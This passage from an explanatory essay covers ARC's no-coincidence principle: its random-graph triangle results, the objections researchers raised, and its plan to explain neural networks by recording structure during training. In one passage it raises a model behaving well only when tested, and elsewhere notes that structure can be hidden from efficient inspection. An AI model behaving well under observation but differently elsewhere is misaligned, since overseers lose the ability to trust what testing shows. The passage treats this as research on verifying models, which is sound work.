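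If each round squares the size of the circuit, 88 rounds raise it to the power 2⁸⁸. The size is still polynomial for any fixed error, but this growth explains why the argument doesn't simply lead to NP = coNP. De Bona suspects that the original conjecture is false. ARC finds the stronger version plausible too, but sees no clear reason to accept the extra assumption.

ARC had earlier proved the principle for triangles in random graphs. The graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, we expect about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A graph with ten million triangles would be 4,500 standard deviations above average. ARC proved that every graph with a surplus somewhat larger than this has a short piece of advice that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number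 of links, which is faster than the obvious ways of counting the triangles.

One kind of advice works for all these graphs. It gives each point a weight, chosen to show that the links are unusually concentrated between heavily weighted points. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents. Because such simple advice covers every case, ARC concluded that these problems were too easy to be a good test of the principle and moved on to circuits.

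A reader of ARC's proposal suggested a version closer to its real goal, with a transformer in place of the circuit and a low average loss at predicting text from some random process in place of property P. The conjecture is then that every transformer with a low loss has advice that V accepts, while 99% of random transformers have none. This version may also be too easy. The advice could be a short seed from which V generates a much longer list of test texts. A low-loss transformer would do well on the list for some seed, and a random one would probably do badly for every seed. V would then be sampling, and the advice wouldn't explain anything about the transformer.

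### Can one theory include both logic and statistics?

Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, at first rejected the idea behind the conjecture. ARC wanted a single formal language for proofs and for statistical arguments such as the one about twin primes. Vaintrob thought these were separate subjects that happened to meet in number theory. Suppose we claim that two groups of bits in a circuit are independent if we model some other part of it as random. That claim is an ordinary mathematical statement and needs its own proof for each circuit. On this view, heuristic arguments would add nothing to logic.

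In 2025, after a conversation with Scott Aaronson, Vaintrob partly changed his mind. The no-coincidence principle convinced him that any full list of reasons has to include both theorems and probability arguments. Suppose a circuit never outputs 1. It might check a range of cases of the Riemann hypothesis and output 1 only if one fails, in which case the reason is a theorem. Or it might output 1 only if a scrambling function produces 100 zeros on one of a few inputs, which has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for each input. A larger circuit could contain both parts, and explaining why it never outputs 1 would require both kinds of argument.

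Vaintrob still doubts that a universal theory is possible. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in any given consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, so some reasons might never be available. ARC's conjecture partly avoids this, because V only has to check whether an argument makes property P plausible. But nobody has written a candidate for V that is known to recognize every kind of reason. Vaintrob recommends studying particular systems in detail instead, and much of ARC's recent work on random networks does this.

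### Regularities with no explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised a different objection. A language model given "Barack" will usually predict "Obama". The full explanation is in American history, which isn't in the weights. The network encodes the link between the two names only as a fact about its training text.

If we accept some facts without explanation, we need to decide where to stop. For example, we might observe in tests that a model behaves well whenever we ask it to. If we accepted that pattern as a brute fact, we would learn nothing about whether the model would behave well elsewhere. But demanding too much explanation is also a problem. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. A search for the best explanation could exhaust its resources rediscovering Newton's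 theory of gravity, which the model never used.

Matolcsi also had doubts about the principle in pure mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Presuming independence between pairs of rows gives a very poor estimate of how many exist. For size 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables and 4,950 pairs of rows, and each pair has about an 8% chance of agreeing in exactly half of their positions. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would be about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰.

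Yet a Hadamard matrix of size 100 exists, and an algebraic construction explains why. Such constructions cover many sizes but not all. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC's researchers had looked for a simple general argument and found none. ARC is therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture is false, or it is true for a simple reason that everyone has missed.

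In 2026 ARC replied to the objection about brute facts by separating facts about the inputs from facts about the computation. We have to learn from data that "Obama" follows "Barack", because this depends on which texts people write. But once we take the distribution of inputs as given, everything the network does is a mathematical fact, and ARC wants to explain all of it. In 2025 it was prepared to accept facts such as the value of a queen in chess without explanation. It now wants to predict from a chess-playing network's weights how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing as many games as the same computing budget allows.

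On this view, an explanation can't treat good behaviour as an unexplained fact about the data. ARC's method would favour the simplest facts about the inputs that account for the network's performance, and a statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation can leave out minor details. ARC hopes that an explanation about as long as the list of weights will capture the structure, and that the estimator can work out the unstructured remainder by running for longer.

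This answers where to stop but makes the task much larger, and ARC acknowledges that explaining everything is more ambitious than its earlier plan. ARC couldn't yet match sampling on a network with 432 weights, using random numbers as inputs and involving no facts about the world.

### Finding the reason

Even if a reason always exists, the no-coincidence principle gives no method for finding it. Under the computational version, an advice string exists, but there may be no efficient algorithm that can produce it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation, but that finding the explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the phenomenon was.

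His argument for the second bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can also find the explanations. But people tend to notice patterns they can understand, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi put it close to zero.

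Cryptography gives us reason to doubt that every failure has a reason we can find, because standard assumptions imply that a finished program or network can contain structure that no efficient inspection can find. We saw a mild form of this problem in the regularity theorem, where a successful observer may exist that no efficient search can find.

In response, ARC wants to watch the network during training and add each new piece of structure to the advice as it appears, so that nobody has to recover it from the finished weights. For example, if the model learns a new fact about chemistry, that fact should be added to the advice at the same time.

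The game-playing network AlphaZero shows what such advice might look like. It learned by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed would reproduce all its weights. That program is, in one sense, a complete explanation of the network, but running it means repeating all of training, which is too slow for an estimator. ARC suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

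Recording the training process also has a practical drawback. Companies often build new models by training an older one further. If nobody recorded the older model's training, the advice would not include its structure. Matolcsi thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

So far, this plan has no worked example. ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure that training can create, no settled way to write them down and no full account of how an estimator should use them. Michael Winer, who wrote ARC's account, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that it would be a serious warning sign if this continued.
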